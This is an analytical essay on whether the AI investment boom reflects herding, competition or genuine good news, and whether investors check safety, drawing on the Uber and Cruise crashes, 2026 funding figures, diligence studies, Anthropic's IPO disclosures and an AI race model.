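In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded the record of her movement each time it changed the label. It never recognised her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to expect people crossing away from a crosswalk.

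Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. A human operator was supposed to take over in an emergency, but she was watching a programme on her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed weak oversight by Arizona and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, which it traced to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager at the time.

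The NTSB did not attribute any of these failures to investors. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that the Arizona team had been preparing to impress Uber's new chief executive, who had considered closing the programme. That is evidence of pressure inside the company, but linking the pressure to investors is an inference. In April 2019, seven months before the NTSB published its findings, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the division. Outsiders don't know what safety checks they made first.

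Herzberg's family settled with Uber. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, and the operator later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Uber handed the division to another developer, Aurora, in 2020.

The evidence of financial pressure is firmer at Cruise. In 2018 SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $2.25 billion in the company, but $1.35 billion was due only when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use. The contract gave Cruise a strong financial reason to launch. It could also have encouraged caution, since cars that kept crashing would not be ready, but that would depend on who judged readiness and on what evidence. General Motors bought out SoftBank in March 2022, so this incentive ended well before Cruise's most serious accident.

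In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

A law firm hired by Cruise blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. It found that staff had tried to show officials the full video but had often failed to mention the dragging, even when a poor internet connection interrupted it. Cruise later admitted submitting a false report to a federal regulator. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

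Two accidents can't show how large investments usually affect safety. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, also raised billions of dollars and has carried passengers without a human driver since 2020. Its published data show far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. A fair test would compare many developers, including those that raised little money and those that had no serious accidents.

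The test would also need records that researchers rarely have. Investors' private files could show whether they asked for crash data, hired an engineer or relied on the lead investor, and whether they checked less when the market was hot. Researchers would then have to match those files with records of injuries and near misses. The venture data behind the hot-market findings cover funding dates, bankruptcies, valuations and patents, and the railway studies rely mainly on prices, dividends and traffic. Researchers can use these data to test whether investors misjudged profits, but the data contain almost nothing on whether investors examined safety.

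## Is the AI boom imitation, competition or a shared response to good news?

Historians still disagree about how much of the railway and dot-com booms was imitation, and the same question applies to the current AI boom. Investors may be copying one another. Companies may be spending heavily because they expect only a few of them to dominate the market. Or investors may be responding to the same evidence that AI works and sells. Any of these would lead many investors and companies to put money into AI at once, so the number doing so doesn't show which explanation is right.

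### Where the money went in 2026

US venture investors put $515.8 billion into companies from January to September 2026, and 82.7% of it went to AI companies, according to figures that NVCA (2026), the industry's trade association, compiles with PitchBook. AI's share was 86% in the first half, which implies roughly 70% in the third quarter, close to the worldwide share of almost two thirds. *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, puts the worldwide total for the nine months at $698.3 billion, double that of a year earlier.

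A few large rounds account for most US venture money. In the first quarter, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30 billion, xAI $20 billion, the self-driving company Waymo $16 billion and the data company Databricks $7 billion, according to GamesBeat's *AI fundings double VC deal value to $267.2B in Q1* (2026). Those five rounds made up about 73% of the quarter's total. Anthropic raised another $65 billion in the second quarter. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together took about 57% of US venture money in the first half of the year.

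Such totals can overstate how much new money is arriving. PitchBook's second-quarter report (2026) notes that investors had already committed $15 billion of Anthropic's $65 billion before the round. The same report shows that AI's share of the number of deals barely changed between 2025 and the first half of 2026, at about 43%, while its share of the money rose from 65.5% to 86%. An explanation of the 2026 boom therefore has to account for very large investments in a few companies, more than for a general rush into AI.

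Fewer venture firms are also deciding where the money goes. According to NVCA, firms raising their fourth or later fund took 88.2% of the money US venture funds raised through September, and only 81 first-time funds finished fundraising. Even if none of these firms copied another, each billion dollars would reflect fewer separate judgements.

### What each explanation predicts

The three explanations predict different reactions when one fact changes and the others stay the same.

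| What changes | Imitation | Competition | Shared good news |
|---|---|---|---|
| A respected fund invests, and the public facts stay the same | Other funds become keener | Little change, unless the money strengthens one competitor | No change |
| Investors learn that the respected fund did no research | Other funds lose interest | No change | No change |
| A rival developer doubles its spending | Others take this as a sign of high demand | Others spend more to avoid falling behind | No change |
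| Revenue falls slightly short of forecasts | Perhaps nothing, perhaps a sudden exit | Spending continues while the prize still looks large | Investment falls in proportion to the news |

Competition is easy to mistake for imitation because companies respond to each other in both cases. Suppose a cloud company builds data centres after its rival does. It is imitating if it treats the rival's spending as evidence that customers will want the computing power. But if it builds because it worries that the rival will take its customers, it is competing, and would build even after learning that the rival had done no research into demand.

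### How researchers look for herding

In 1992, Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny published the best-known measure of clustered trading. Suppose that half of all the trades funds make in a quarter are purchases, but eight of the ten funds that trade a particular share buy it. The proportion of buyers is 80%, which is 30 percentage points above the expected 50%. If each of the ten funds had tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the proportion would still differ from 50% by about 12 points on average. The measure subtracts those 12 points from the 30, leaving 18 as its estimate of clustering. Researchers then average the result over many shares and quarters.

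Lakonishok and colleagues applied the measure to 769 American funds, most of them pension funds, and found an average of 2.7 percentage points. If half of all trades in a quarter were purchases, about 52.7% of the funds trading a typical share would have been on the same side. Clustering was stronger in small companies' shares, at about 6 points, but still modest.

The measure doesn't show why funds cluster. If all eight buyers had read the same earnings report, the result would still be 18 points. It also doesn't show which fund traded first, and it counts a $1 million purchase the same as a $1 billion one.

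In 2004 Richard Sias found that when many institutions bought a share in one quarter, institutions tended to buy it in the next quarter too. Some were continuing their own purchases, but others were following different institutions. Sias thought the followers were most likely inferring information from each other's trades, but news that reached some funds a few months late would create a similar pattern.

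In 2014, Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, who ran the London experiment with finance professionals, fitted a model with a slow dealer to a year of trades in one American company, Ashland. On average they classified 2% of traders as herd buyers and 4% as herd sellers, though on some days the share passed 10%. The model can separate herding from a reaction to private news because it specifies how a trader with a good or bad signal should act at each price. But it needs a long run of trades at constantly changing prices.

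None of these methods suits the private rounds that financed most AI developers. Public records of a round show purchases but almost never refusals, so the expected and actual proportions of buyers are both close to 100%. The 1992 measure would therefore show almost no herding even if every fund had copied the lead investor.

A better test for imitation in private funding rounds would look at cases where an investor withdraws for reasons unrelated to the developer. Suppose a famous fund planned to back a developer but had to withdraw because its own backers ran short of cash. If other funds then lost interest, imitation would be a likely reason, provided that the developer could easily replace the missing money and advice.

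### A race for a few dominant positions

Companies can invest too much even when each one studies the market carefully and ignores its rivals' opinions. Suppose two developers compete for a market that will yield $400 billion in profit before investment costs. They can serve the whole market by investing $100 billion each. If they invest equally, they split the profit equally, but if one invests $150 billion and the other $100 billion, the bigger spender takes three quarters. The table shows what a developer earns after subtracting its own investment.

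| Developer's own investment | Rival invests $100 billion | Rival invests $150 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $0 |
| $150 billion | $150 billion | $50 billion |

A developer earns $50 billion more by investing $150 billion, whatever its rival does. Both therefore invest that much, spending $300 billion in total when $200 billion would have been enough. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes the same trap, in which heavy investment is the dominant choice for any large firm. Neither developer in the example has copied the other or misjudged the market. But if the market turns out to be worth only half as much, each loses $50 billion.

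*The AI investment race*, a July 2026 working paper by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, develops this idea into a fuller model. Firms compete over time for a few dominant positions. A firm that commits more capital improves its own chances partly by reducing its rivals' chances, and it ignores their loss. Firms can also gain a head start by investing before they know how productive the technology will be.

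Debt makes the model's busts worse. AI hardware is specialised, so a firm that can't repay its loans has to sell its hardware to other AI firms, which are probably short of money at the same time. Prices fall, and losses grow with the amount of debt. Larger booms therefore end in deeper busts, and a boom lasts only if the technology proves highly productive.

Rungcharoenkitkul calibrated the model with company accounts and disclosed deals. Under a conservative baseline, firms invest about 1.5 times the amount that would be best for society. This rises to about three times when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra customers. Presumably, extra capacity then takes more business from rivals and serves fewer new users. Rungcharoenkitkul also maps the financial ties between firms and finds that trouble at one could spread through a chain of others, especially when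 the network is concentrated.

The estimate of 1.5 comes from a model that assumes a race, so it can't be used as evidence that a race is happening. An imitation model might fit the same spending figures, as the dot-com example suggests. The race model also covers what companies invest, and explains less about why a pension fund or a venture firm gives them the money.

The five largest cloud and internet companies were set to spend more than $1 trillion on AI equipment and buildings in 2025 and 2026, according to BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026). That spending was outpacing their earnings, and some were borrowing to cover it. In the report's version of the contest model, the sector's total profit after investment costs falls as the companies invest more. It could turn negative if AI is only half as productive as expected and some of the financing is withdrawn.

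Surplus chips from this boom may also be less useful to later companies than the telecoms boom's surplus cable was. AI chips have short useful lives (Kshirsagar and Chen, *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, 2026), so they may be out of date by the time a new competitor could buy them.

### When suppliers finance their customers

Some of the largest investors in AI developers also sell to them. In a circular deal, a chip maker or cloud company buys a stake in a developer, and the developer commits to buying chips or computing power over several years. The BIS judges that such deals account for a sizeable share of the sector's financing and expected revenue. Companies disclose few of the terms, and the same asset may serve as security for more than one loan.

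Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. The developer announces a $10 billion funding round and the chip maker announces $10 billion in sales. If the chips cost $4 billion to make, the chip maker has in effect paid $4 billion for a stake with a stated price of $10 billion. Another investor may take the funding as a sign that a well-informed company backs the developer, and the sales as separate evidence of strong demand for chips, even though both come from the same transaction.

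A supplier can have sound reasons for such a deal. It may know from orders how fast the developer is growing, and it may want to keep the developer from switching to a rival's chips. Competition explains its investment well. Imitation becomes a danger afterwards, when other investors treat a purchase made for commercial advantage as an independent judgement that the developer is worth the price.

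### What revenue can explain

Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence that the AI boom is not pure herding. It reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Fortune reported that November, from the company's filing, that it had been $1.4 billion a year earlier. Revenue grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third, so it must have been about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second.

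Investors in the first-quarter round valued Anthropic at $350 billion before adding their money, and three months later investors valued it at $900 billion, according to PitchBook. Each valuation was between 18 and 20 times the company's annual revenue at that quarter's pace, so revenue growth explains most of the increase. Investors in the second round had not yet seen the full quarter's results, but they could probably see which way sales were heading, and they could have responded to that growth without watching one another.

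It doesn't explain why they paid 19 times revenue in the first place. That multiple depends on a forecast of how long the growth will last and how much of it will become profit, and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. Investors can't get such a forecast from the accounts, so they might well copy it from one another. Some of the revenue may also come from start-ups that pay for Anthropic's models with venture money, in which case the boom is partly raising the revenue that seems to justify it.

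Evidence that the technology works is also public. BIS reports that studies of particular tasks, such as coding and writing, often find time savings of 20% to 50%, although most estimates for whole economies put the extra productivity growth below one percentage point a year. Investors pay attention to what new models can do, and some describe changing their minds because of the products, though the evidence here comes from only a few interviews. In Garfinkle (2026), *Portfolio review takes on a new urgency for VCs*, the investor Kamran Ansari estimates that 10% to 20% of the companies in his portfolio, beyond the usual failures, have become very vulnerable because of AI. He had also cooled on the AI search company Perplexity because Google caught up with it so quickly.

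In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume that firms invest rationally and work out how large a productivity boom they must expect to justify their spending. Depending on the assumptions, the boom would have to add between 5 and 58 percentage points to economic growth in total by 2030. Because the method assumes rational investment, it can't detect herding. But if the extra growth by 2030 turns out to be well below 5 points, that would mean the companies were too optimistic, for whatever reason.

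*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) reports that share prices have run far ahead of what debt markets imply. Shareholders and lenders seem to disagree about the outlook, but they could believe the same forecast and still value a company's shares and debt very differently. A lender gets back no more than the loan and the interest, while a shareholder's gains have no limit if AI succeeds. The gap alone therefore doesn't show that shareholders are imitating one another.

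### Where imitation has most room

Imitation should matter most when investors have little evidence beyond each other's choices. In 2025 three young AI companies, Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection AI, each raised a $2 billion round, according to PitchBook's *Emerging Tech Indicator*. The first two had not released a product when they raised the money, so revenue can't explain those two investments.

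These investments still don't prove herding. Every investor knew that both companies had founders who had held senior posts at OpenAI. A fund could also have reasoned that a small chance of owning part of a dominant developer was worth the price.

One company's valuation may also influence another's. PitchBook reports that investors use the largest AI valuations as benchmarks for companies at every stage. In the first half of 2026, the median AI start-up raising its first major round after seed funding was valued at $83 million before the new money, compared with $44 million for other start-ups. An investor who arrives at $83 million by looking at similar deals is relying on what others decided to pay. Faster growth could justify some of the difference, but these figures don't show how much.

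PitchBook also thinks headline valuations can make investors compete harder for shares in the most popular companies, even though many investors in a round pay less than the headline price. In an interview in the same report, the venture investor Nisha Dua said the institutions that back venture funds "are chasing where capital is already going". She added that they do this because they expect the biggest returns there, and that expectation could be a shared belief about technology. Dua's firm promises to find investments that others overlook, so she has some interest in describing the rest of the market as a herd.

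The last venture boom shows that many investors can be badly wrong at once. Shares in companies that last raised money in 2021 now sell for 59.1% less than they did in that round, according to *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars in the first half* (Dina, 2026). But interest rates were very low in 2021, which lifted prices in most markets, so many of those investors could have made the same mistake without copying each other.

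### How much each explanation can carry

Shared good news probably explains most of the demand for shares in developers with fast-growing revenue, and Anthropic's two funding rounds are the clearest case. It is a weak explanation for $2 billion rounds in companies with no product to sell. Competition better explains why cloud companies keep building when their spending outpaces their earnings, and why suppliers finance their own customers. It could also push total investment far too high even if every forecast were honest and independent.

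Imitation is plausible among funds that join a round late, value a start-up by comparing it with others or back a company with no product. Nobody has measured how much money it accounts for. Imitation may also build on competition and shared responses to good news, since outsiders can think a cloud company has found strong demand when it is spending to keep up with a rival.

Funds already hold much of the missing evidence. Many write memos before they invest, and useful memos would record the fund's estimate of the company's prospects before and after it learned who else was investing. Researchers would also need the memos' dates, the memos for rejected deals, and the full terms of suppliers' deals. If a fund raised its estimate after learning who the lead investor was, while the revenue figures stayed the same, the increase would directly measure imitation.

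## Do AI investors check safety before they pay?

Funds seldom publish their investment memos, so outsiders learn about diligence mostly from interviews and surveys. One study used mobile phone locations. Most of this evidence is about diligence in general rather than safety.

### Are investors checking less?

In December 2025 Business Insider interviewed several venture investors for *2025 was the year of VC FOMO* ("fear of missing out"). Cathy Gao of Sapphire Ventures said investors were doing less due diligence to avoid losing deals. Investors got less information and less time with a start-up's team, then had to "take it or leave it". The others talked mainly about prices and the fear of missing a winner. Deedy Das of Menlo Ventures could think of almost 20 companies with billion-dollar valuations and no revenue. Steve Brotman of Alpha Partners said large funds are "paid to be in the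 next OpenAI". These remarks explain why a fund might hurry, but only Gao said investors were checking less.

The title of Peter Walker's post from the same month, *VCs Are Spending More Time on Diligence Not Less* (2025), contradicts her. Walker used records from more than 2,000 American venture funds that are clients of Carta, the financial software company where he works. The median fund normally invests about 20% of its money a year. Funds that started in 2020 and 2021 had invested 60% within two years. Later funds have been slower, and even those that started in 2025 have not matched the pace of 2021.

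Walker infers from funds' slower spending that they are checking more carefully. But a fund may also spend slowly because it finds fewer companies it likes, or because it doubts it can raise another fund soon. *Fund Economics Report 2025* (Shad and Dowd, 2025) gives a similar figure from Carta's records, but it too measures spending pace, not diligence. The median 2022 fund had invested 67% of its money after nearly four years, compared with around 80% for most other recent funds.

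Gao and Walker could both be right if investors rush their checks only on the companies that everybody wants. Suppose venture funds used to spend 100 hours examining every company, and now spend 120 hours on 95 companies out of 100 and 40 hours on the other five. The median time spent on a company has risen by a fifth. But if those five companies receive 73% of the money, as the five largest rounds did in the first quarter of 2026, the average weighted by dollars invested has fallen from 100 hours to about 62.

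Carta's data can't confirm this, because Walker does not separate AI deals or crowded deals from the rest. Most of Carta's clients are also too small to lead the largest rounds. Carta's *Q4 2025 VC Fund Performance* covers 2,906 funds, about 89% of which manage less than $100 million. Together they manage $120.7 billion. Five companies raised $195.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026).

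Fu and Taylor (2024), in *Due Diligence and the Allocation of Venture Capital*, came closer to measuring diligence. They used anonymous phone-location data to estimate how long investors and start-up employees spent together in person during the 18 months before an investment. They assumed a phone belonged to a venture firm's employee if it was near the firm's office on at least five working days a month for two months. They counted a meeting when that phone appeared near the start-up's office, or a start-up employee's phone near the venture firm's. Their sample covers about 22,000 American deals from 2018 to 2023.

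The eventual investor in a start-up spent 13% fewer hours with it when twice as many other investors had met it. If that pattern holds over a wider range, an investor who would spend 100 hours on a company that two others had met would spend about 66 on one that sixteen others had met. Investors also spent 15% to 34% fewer hours when their sector was unusually busy, and 22% fewer when their firm had done twice as many recent deals per employee. Corporate investors, hedge funds and other asset managers spent less time than traditional venture funds.

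Deals with less diligence had more extreme results, both good and bad, but their average returns were usually no lower. Fu and Taylor estimate that doubling the hours spent on diligence would add value worth about 6% of the amount invested, because investors would less often put too much into weak companies or too little into strong ones.

Their method misses video calls, phone calls and time spent reading documents. In deals where they detected at least one meeting, they counted 32 hours on average, while the venture capitalists surveyed by Gompers and colleagues reported 118 hours of diligence per investment. The phone data also end in January 2023, before most of the current AI boom. Their finding is still good evidence that investors check less when a deal is crowded, and it makes Gao's account more believable.

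It is weaker evidence that investors check less because they trust the crowd. Fu and Taylor's explanation is that a careful investor may lose the deal to a faster one. Such an investor would like more evidence but doesn't have time to get it, whereas Carol, in the cascade example, doesn't want more because another signal would not change her decision.

The Information (2022) reported that investors were taking longer to close deals now that there was less competition. In one case, the investment firm Insight withdrew an offer after checking references, which almost never happened a year earlier.

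Investors also rely on one another. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *When Venture Capital's Speed Runs Ahead of Its Due Diligence*, the law professors Yifat Aran and Nizan Geslevich Packin discuss what the investor Bill Gurley calls "proxy due diligence", in which a fund trusts the reputation of its co-investors instead of checking for itself. They argue that the law does little to discourage this. Fund contracts often make managers liable only for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Outsiders who sue a fund usually have to prove that it had a special duty to advise them, or that it knew about the problem or deliberately ignored it. This could even discourage funds from checking, since a fund that finds a danger then knows about it.

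### What AI tools add to diligence

The venture firms that Hellmann and colleagues interviewed use AI to turn pitch decks, call transcripts and financial models into searchable records. Some also use it to compare a company's figures with outside sources, look for signs of fraud or find risky clauses in contracts. A few use it to look for weak arguments in a memo before the partners meet. This could leave partners more time for difficult questions, but several firms described using the saved time to make an offer sooner. Others avoid hot funding rounds or take longer to agree a price.

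The interviews also contain direct evidence that investors rely on each other. When a famous firm leads an early round, others treat its participation as a proxy for diligence. Smaller firms often wait for the lead investor to set the terms and hope to get some of the remaining shares. One fund invests by algorithm, has no investment committee and never leads a round. It judges founders partly by the past results of their earlier investors. If many funds worked this way, later investors in a start-up would add little evidence to what the first ones had gathered.

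None of the tools that Hellmann and colleagues describe tests whether a start-up's model is dangerous. This is not surprising, because they asked how investors use AI, not how investors examine the companies that develop it.

### Who asks about safety?

Some investors' questionnaires cover safety. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), from the University of Tennessee, begins with three questions for a 15-minute call: whether the company can give a live demonstration with inputs the investor chooses, what gross margin it earns on AI, and who its three biggest customers are and what they use the product for every day. An investor who stopped after that call would learn almost nothing about safety. The first full topic is whether the company's AI is real or relies on hidden human workers. Later questions cover what the company's AI agents have permission to do, whether someone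 can reverse their actions, and whether anyone has red-teamed the system, meaning attacked it on purpose to find its faults.

A few funds have made public statements. Radical Ventures, which invests only in AI, has published a framework for assessing early-stage companies that draws on its internal diligence. It has also turned down certain start-ups over AI safety risks, according to The Logic's *As AI funding booms, Radical Ventures launches new tool*. Turning down a deal could cost the fund a profit, so these refusals are stronger evidence than published principles that it actually checks safety.

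Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* commits the firm to making sure the companies it invests in look for "potentially dangerous emergent capabilities" and test their software thoroughly. Paladin could keep that promise by pressing companies after it invests, so the promise doesn't show what Paladin checks beforehand.

By February 2024, more than 100 venture funds and other technology organisations had signed voluntary commitments on responsible AI, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Venture Coalition Commitments Encourage Responsible AI Development in Absence of Regulatory Guidance*. The law firm predicted that signatories would ask start-ups for risk forecasts, testing plans and evidence of red-teaming, but signing the commitments doesn't show that a fund did so.

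Fewer than half of the venture investors in a small survey included responsible AI in their due diligence, according to UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026). This is the closest thing to a figure for how common such questions are. Reframe Venture, which promotes responsible investing, and two partner organisations ran the survey of 56 investors between September 2025 and February 2026 (Fehlinger, *Pioneering VC Survey*, 2026). About 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But only 14% rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risk as "good", according to *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* (2026), an ImpactAlpha article by Reframe's research lead. Just 27% thought they had enough in-house expertise, while 74% felt confident about environmental, social and governance issues in general.

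The 14% is only eight of 56 respondents. Even if Reframe had chosen its respondents at random, the true share could easily be between 7% and 26%. They were volunteers, who probably care more about the subject than most investors. The organisers were still appealing for more participants in *Almost year end wrap up* (Reframe Venture, 2025), when they had 50 responses and a target of 100. They also offer investors a diligence tool and training, so they have some interest in finding a gap between belief and practice.

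"Responsible AI" is also much broader than safety from severe harm. According to Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI*, the survey covered how firms assess matters such as the source of training data, dependence on outside models, and governance. A fund that asks whether a start-up had the right to use its data could therefore say it checks responsible AI, even if it never asks whether the model could help someone make a weapon. A fund that did ask about weapons would almost certainly count that as responsible AI too. The share of these investors who check for severe harm is therefore probably well below half.

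Many AI investors may have good reason not to check safety. A fund that backs a scheduling app built on one of Anthropic's models can plausibly leave it to Anthropic to assess whether the model could help someone make weapons. A fund that buys part of Anthropic itself doesn't have that excuse, but outsiders rarely learn what the lead investors in the largest rounds asked about safety.

### Anthropic's warnings and its buyers

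The filing for Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 shows more clearly what a frontier developer told investors before they paid. Its risk section fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). An average reader would need about five hours to read the section's 69,800 words.

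Besides the warning about existential risk, Anthropic told investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. It added that because its models now contribute to its research, AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also warned that a serious accident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt them all.

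The length of these warnings is a poor guide to the size of the danger. Anthropic wrote them, and shareholders usually find it harder to sue a company over a risk it had disclosed beforehand. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic even warned that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". He found that the section mentions people's overreliance on AI only once and doesn't mention their loss of skills.

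The warnings deterred few buyers. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares at $83 each. Orders reportedly came to six or seven times the shares available, and the price rose 17% on the first day, to about $97.

Those orders exceed real demand. They are not binding, and investors who expect to receive only part of what they ask for often ask for more than they want. For example, a fund that wants $50 million of shares and expects to receive a sixth of its order would ask for $300 million. If every fund did the same, orders would be six times supply even though investors wanted exactly the number of shares on sale. Investors who hear about heavy orders may also take them as a sign of quality and copy the other buyers.

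The first-day rise gave the original buyers a paper profit of almost $14 billion, but companies and their banks often price a new share below what they expect it to trade for. Other investors were willing to pay more than $83, but the rise doesn't show what they thought about safety.

Strong demand for the shares does not show whether buyers considered the warnings. Some may have ignored them and relied on the presence of well-known funds, and funds that track a share index buy whatever the index contains without reading any prospectus. But buyers could also have studied the warnings and still thought the shares were cheap.

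Buyers may instead have allowed for the risk in the price. Suppose one buyer thinks a share is worth $100 unless an accident destroys the company, and puts the chance of such an accident at 17%. Another thinks a share is worth only $84.70 without an accident, and puts the chance at 2%. Both would pay up to $83, so researchers can't tell from the price which of them is typical. They could learn more by asking buyers to estimate the risk before and after reading the filing.

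Buyers may also have taken the warnings seriously but had no financial reason to act on the worst of them. Someone who pays $83 can't lose more than $83, however much an accident harms others. And if AI killed everyone, investors who had bought government bonds instead would be no better off. A buyer who believed the warnings about existential risk might therefore refuse to invest on moral grounds, but would have no financial reason to demand a lower price.

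This last interpretation needs the fewest assumptions, because it applies to buyers whether or not they read the filing. It is also the most discouraging, because a longer or more honest risk section would not change what buyers stand to lose.

### What could share prices reveal?

A listed developer's share price after an accident could help show which risks investors care about. Researchers would first estimate how far the price would have moved that day without the accident. For example, if a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market and the market falls 2%, the share should fall by about 2.4%. If it falls 5%, researchers would attribute the other 2.6 percentage points to the accident, provided there was no other important news.

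Share prices can fall when an AI product shows a fault. In February 2023 Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot making a mistake about a space telescope. The mistake hurt nobody, but investors worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft. Their reaction fits the view that share prices respond to threats to a company's revenue, whether or not anyone is in danger.

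A serious accident would allow a better test if researchers also looked at rival developers' share prices. These should rise if investors expected customers to switch to a safer company, and fall if investors believed Anthropic's warning that one accident could bring regulation on everyone. Even then, the price changes would measure only what shareholders expected to lose, which leaves out most of the harm to the victims.

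Anthropic had been listed for only a few weeks by early December 2026, so its price history was too short to measure how its shares react to AI accidents. Alphabet and Microsoft have longer price histories, but they earn so much from other products that a small AI accident might not visibly affect their shares.

### Who has more reason to check?

An insurer collects a limited premium and may have to pay a very large claim, which is almost the reverse of a venture fund's position. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

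Insurers worry especially about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. On average it pays $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million. But if all 1,000 use the same AI model and the claims come from a single fault that affects them all, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of paying $1 billion. It still pays $10 million a year on average, but it could go bankrupt.

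An exclusion is evidence that an insurer finds the risk hard to price, not that it has examined any developer's safeguards. Once the insurer has excluded the risk, it no longer has a reason to examine them. These policies also mostly cover businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop frontier models. Insurers may also imitate one another, since standard wording makes it easy to adopt the same exclusion.

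Lenders gain nothing extra when a risky plan succeeds, so they have more reason than shareholders to oppose it. But if a loan is secured on a data centre that another company could rent, the lender may recover much of its money after an accident even if it never understood the model that caused the accident.

The largest pension and sovereign funds have a better reason to care about harm to others, because they own shares in companies across the economy. In the earlier example, a $20 million inspection would save the developer $250 million on average and everyone else $2.25 billion, but an investor with 2% of the developer would gain only $5 million. Norway's sovereign fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. If it owned the same share of the developer, and all the harm to others fell on listed companies, the fund would gain about $37.5 million, enough to justify paying for the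 whole inspection itself. But if only a third of that harm fell on listed companies and the rest on households and governments, the fund would gain $15 million, which would not cover the cost.

Three in four of the large institutions interviewed for ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* saw AI's harm to others as a significant long-term investment risk. (LPs, or limited partners, are the institutions that supply venture funds with money.) However, only 19% of survey respondents thought they had enough expertise in-house. These institutions can question the venture funds they invest in, and about half of the venture investors in Reframe's survey expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised money.

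Shareholders in listed companies can also ask for information. In February 2024, 37.5% of votes at Apple's annual meeting, including those of Norway's fund, supported a request for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. That is a lot of support for a proposal that management opposed, but the proposal concerned Apple's use of AI in its business, not dangerous capabilities. At Anthropic, the founders' special shares could make such a request easier to defeat.

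### Would a slower investor ask about safety?

Neither Fu and Taylor nor Reframe can show whether funds cut safety checks when a deal is crowded. Fu and Taylor used phone data to count hours but didn't know what anyone discussed, and Reframe asked investors about topics without recording hours or how many rivals wanted each deal. Suppose a fund spends 100 hours on a deal few rivals want, including two on safety, but only 66 hours on a crowded one. It might keep the two hours on safety because its own backers ask about the subject, or drop them first because it loses little by missing a harm that falls on others. The phone data would be the same in both cases.

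More than half of the investors in Reframe's survey left responsible AI out of their diligence altogether. So few reported having the necessary expertise that most of this group probably never had a safety check for herding to shorten. Their lack of skill and incentive explains the omission better than herding does. The survey took place during a boom, however, so some of the group may have asked more about safety in calmer years.

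Herding could still weaken the checks of funds that do ask about safety, such as Radical. Researchers could test this by comparing how such a fund examined similar companies when it had few rival investors and when it had many. They would need to count the safety questions it asked, the test records it obtained and the deals it refused. Meeting length alone would not be enough, because a shorter meeting might have left out only the discussion of sales.

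## Does a flood of money make developers race harder and take less care?

Most AI investors probably never had a safety check to drop, so if their money makes AI more dangerous, the main reason is likely to be what developers do with it. A developer could spend an extra billion dollars on longer tests or on a faster model, and its choice depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Researchers have studied that choice mostly with formal models of a race and have much less evidence from real developers.

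### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

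A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much it minds losing. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level depends on Δ, its lead over the second team:

s = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e

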